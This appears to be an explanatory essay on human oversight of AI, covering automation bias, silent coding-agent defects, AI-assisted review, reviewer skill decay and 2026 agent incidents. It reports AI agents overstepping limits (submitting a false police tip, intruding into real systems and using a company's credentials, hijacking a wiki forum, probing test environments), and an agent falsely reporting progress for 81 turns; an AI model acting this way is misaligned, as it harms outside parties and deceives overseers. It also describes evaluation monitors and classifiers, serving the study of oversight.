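Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale, so the systems in wide use tend to be those whose failures look plausible. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. Each satisfactory use can widen the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't measure it.

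### Errors that announce themselves

Language models often invented functions that don't exist when writing code, and some programmers who saw this lost confidence in them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) replied in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that these errors do the least harm, because the program fails as soon as someone runs it. He was more worried about code that runs without an error message but does the wrong thing.

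Chris Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, agreed that hallucinations are the least dangerous errors but thought the programmers who lost confidence over them were right to. If a tool gets something so basic and easy to check wrong, he argued, it will certainly get subtler things wrong too. In his view, people can use these tools well only if they expect errors everywhere.

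Willison is mainly concerned with how much harm an error does, while Krycho is mainly concerned with what it reveals about the rest of the code. A harmless error can still be a good reason to check everything around it. Krycho's inference is the same as the one in the Ability Model, so it holds only if systems that invent many functions also make many silent mistakes.

If Krycho is right, fixing the harmless errors gives programmers less reason to look for silent ones. Willison notes that some coding agents already run their own code, detect invented functions and correct them. This saves the programmer time, but the agent may make as many silent mistakes as before. How much this matters depends on whether seeing the obvious errors would have led the programmer to find the silent ones.

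### Supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared visible and silent errors in one experiment. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

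Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager would have learned little by asking how sure they were. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

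Most participants did some checking of their own, but it often couldn't have exposed the defect:

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants had evidence of a defect in front of them and didn't recognise it, like the control-room students who opened the right readings but missed what those readings showed.

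A visible failure did not clearly make people better at finding silent defects. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round of three tasks, and about the same share of those that came after it. Among the later defects, they fixed 12 of the 24 that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that a failure makes people more alert, and that one success is enough to undo the effect.

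The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. But if extra alertness had simply worn off, detection should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The 9% figure comes from only six people, and the rise from 39% to 50% immediately after a failure could easily be chance.

Learning about their silent mistakes may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they saw which of their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant described checking more thoroughly after learning that a seemingly good solution had failed. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

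### Evidence that nobody uses

A silent error can leave traces that an attentive reader could find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, so there was often plenty of time to catch it.

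The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report looked like normal progress, but anyone who checked the recipient would have found the mistake.

Wang and colleagues suggest having independent judges read this unused evidence. They did not examine successful runs, so their study can't show how well this would work. If successful runs also contain many apparent contradictions, the judges would raise many false alarms. Another limitation is that an AI model did the annotation, although the researchers compared part of it with human labels.

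### When AI helps people check AI

People checking difficult AI outputs can get help from another AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) tested whether this help improves their judgement. The study includes 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive.

Three people judged each question in each of three conditions, and the researchers used the most common answer. In the first, people worked alone. In the second, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order and with short reasons. In the third, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers for which it had high confidence.

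Shi and colleagues define the "opportunity" as the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong, and the "risk" as the share for which the reverse is true. For oversight, the most important measure is

q₀ = P(people are right | the model is wrong),

the share of the model's mistakes on which people reach the right answer. The percentages for questions the model got right, and those in the last row, are calculated from the reported figures:

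| | Alone, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's help | Alone, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Right where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Right where the model was wrong (q₀) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Either people or the model right | 78% | 72% | 77% | 71% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with AI help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. They improved only on questions the model got right, which is of little use to a company that already has the model's answers. The last row shows the highest accuracy possible from choosing between people's answers and the model's. Sonnet's help lowered it by about six points.

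Results from one set of questions suggest that the help made people less willing to call any plan unsafe. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. On safe plans, their accuracy rose with help.

Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet ranked highest, so they weren't following its ranking.

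These results don't prove that the help caused the decline, because the team can't confirm that it assigned people to the conditions at random. "Wrong" refers to the model's answer in a separate test, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web in that test, but the assistants people used could not. The team also chose questions that models often get wrong, so people saw far more errors than they would with a highly reliable system. Rarer errors would probably be even harder to catch because of the prevalence effect.

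People still have something to contribute, because their mistakes correlated less with a model's (0.41) than the two models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). But it is hard to know when to prefer the human answer. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even with the best-performing rule for choosing between answers in each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source, human or model.

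One suggestion is to show people evidence without the model's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in a study of fact-checking. Another is to ask people for their judgement before they see any advice, as Pesapane recommends for radiologists.

### Checking skill that fades

These experiments test people with whatever skill they already have, and in Dell'Acqua's model, anyone who makes an effort finds the truth. Gan and Gan instead model how skill fades unless practice or training restores it, and how much an organisation should spend on maintaining it. The organisation's reviewers normally have the help of an automated checker, but it sometimes stops working.

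The model measures skill by how well people tell errors from correct work. People and the checker each contribute evidence, and in the paper's numerical example these contributions add up to

d′² = 0.25 + reviewers' skill + checker's contribution,

where d′ is sensitivity and 0.25 stands for what people can do without special training. Reviewers reject 5% of correct outputs. The table shows what happens after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails:

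| Checker's contribution | Skill the organisation keeps | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation lets skill fade because a better checker makes skill less useful day to day. With the weakest checker, raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 increases the share of errors caught from 53% to 87%. With the best checker, the same improvement increases the share only from 99.3% to 99.9%, which doesn't justify much training.

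This can be a sensible choice. Over a long period that includes failures of the checker, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. The danger is greater if errors are more common or more harmful while the checker is down, for example because an attacker waits for that moment.

Retraining people after a failure doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help. An organisation that needs a skill level of at least 1 until the training helps must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37.

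The percentages in the table come from a simulation, so they are not forecasts for any real organisation. The fall in unaided detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics is consistent with the model but could have other causes. The model also assumes that the organisation knows when the checker has failed, so it can start training people immediately or ask them to reject more outputs. With the best checker, accepting a 20% false-alarm rate instead of 5% would raise detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

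If the checker stops catching one kind of error without any warning, nobody will know to respond. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing both the checker and unaided reviewers on new cases with known answers, adding planted errors if natural ones are too rare. Correcting small visible errors can't replace these tests, because it may not maintain the skill needed to find serious errors.

### What AI companies changed in 2026

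In 2026 several AI agents did things on real websites and computers that nobody had asked for. The companies' responses show what kinds of error lead an institution to act. One of the smaller errors happened on 18 July, while Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

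The police marked the tip as spam, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They later called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the incident unacceptable. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on 7 October, which was 81 days after the tip. The error would have been obvious to someone who knew about both the tip and the test, but the police had no reason to connect the tip with an AI test, and Anthropic, which had run the test, hadn't noticed the tip.

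Anthropic had already found more serious incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, according to a separate Fortune (2026) article. In one incident, a software package reached 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner, and Claude obtained and used that company's credentials.

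Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen runs a week would take about 18 years, on average, to reach one. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. Whether they see a serious incident therefore depends mostly on what the automated monitors flag, and being more vigilant would not help them with transcripts they never see.

Anthropic's changes after these incidents relied heavily on automated controls. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over records of recent evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*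 (2026) reports that staff reassigned to security work had to meet certain criteria before returning to their old roles. These measures followed serious intrusions, including one at another company, rather than small visible errors.

Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in all its internal evaluations is a better example of small errors leading to a large change. The company announced the suspension in its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered the police tip and other actions whose impact it called minimal. Still, the summer's serious incidents had already given Anthropic reason to treat small ones as warnings. The suspension also prevents some mistakes without depending on anyone to notice them.

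OpenAI began publishing a list of its agents' misbehaviour after outsiders had exposed one incident. In early September, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) described a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, but OpenAI may already have been planning the framework.

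By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI's published list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. So even a severe error can go undetected for months, and the list can include only errors that someone has found.

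### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

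Making people aware of the risk may not help much on its own, because warnings seem to work best where checking is easy, and many high-risk decisions are hard to check. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the automatic checks were incomplete but still missed most of the silent defects.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. US rules for nuclear reactor operators are more concrete. To keep active status, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every licensed operator also takes an annual operating test.

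Gan and Gan suggest similar rules that would require people who check AI to do a minimum amount of checking unaided and to take regular tests on cases with known answers.
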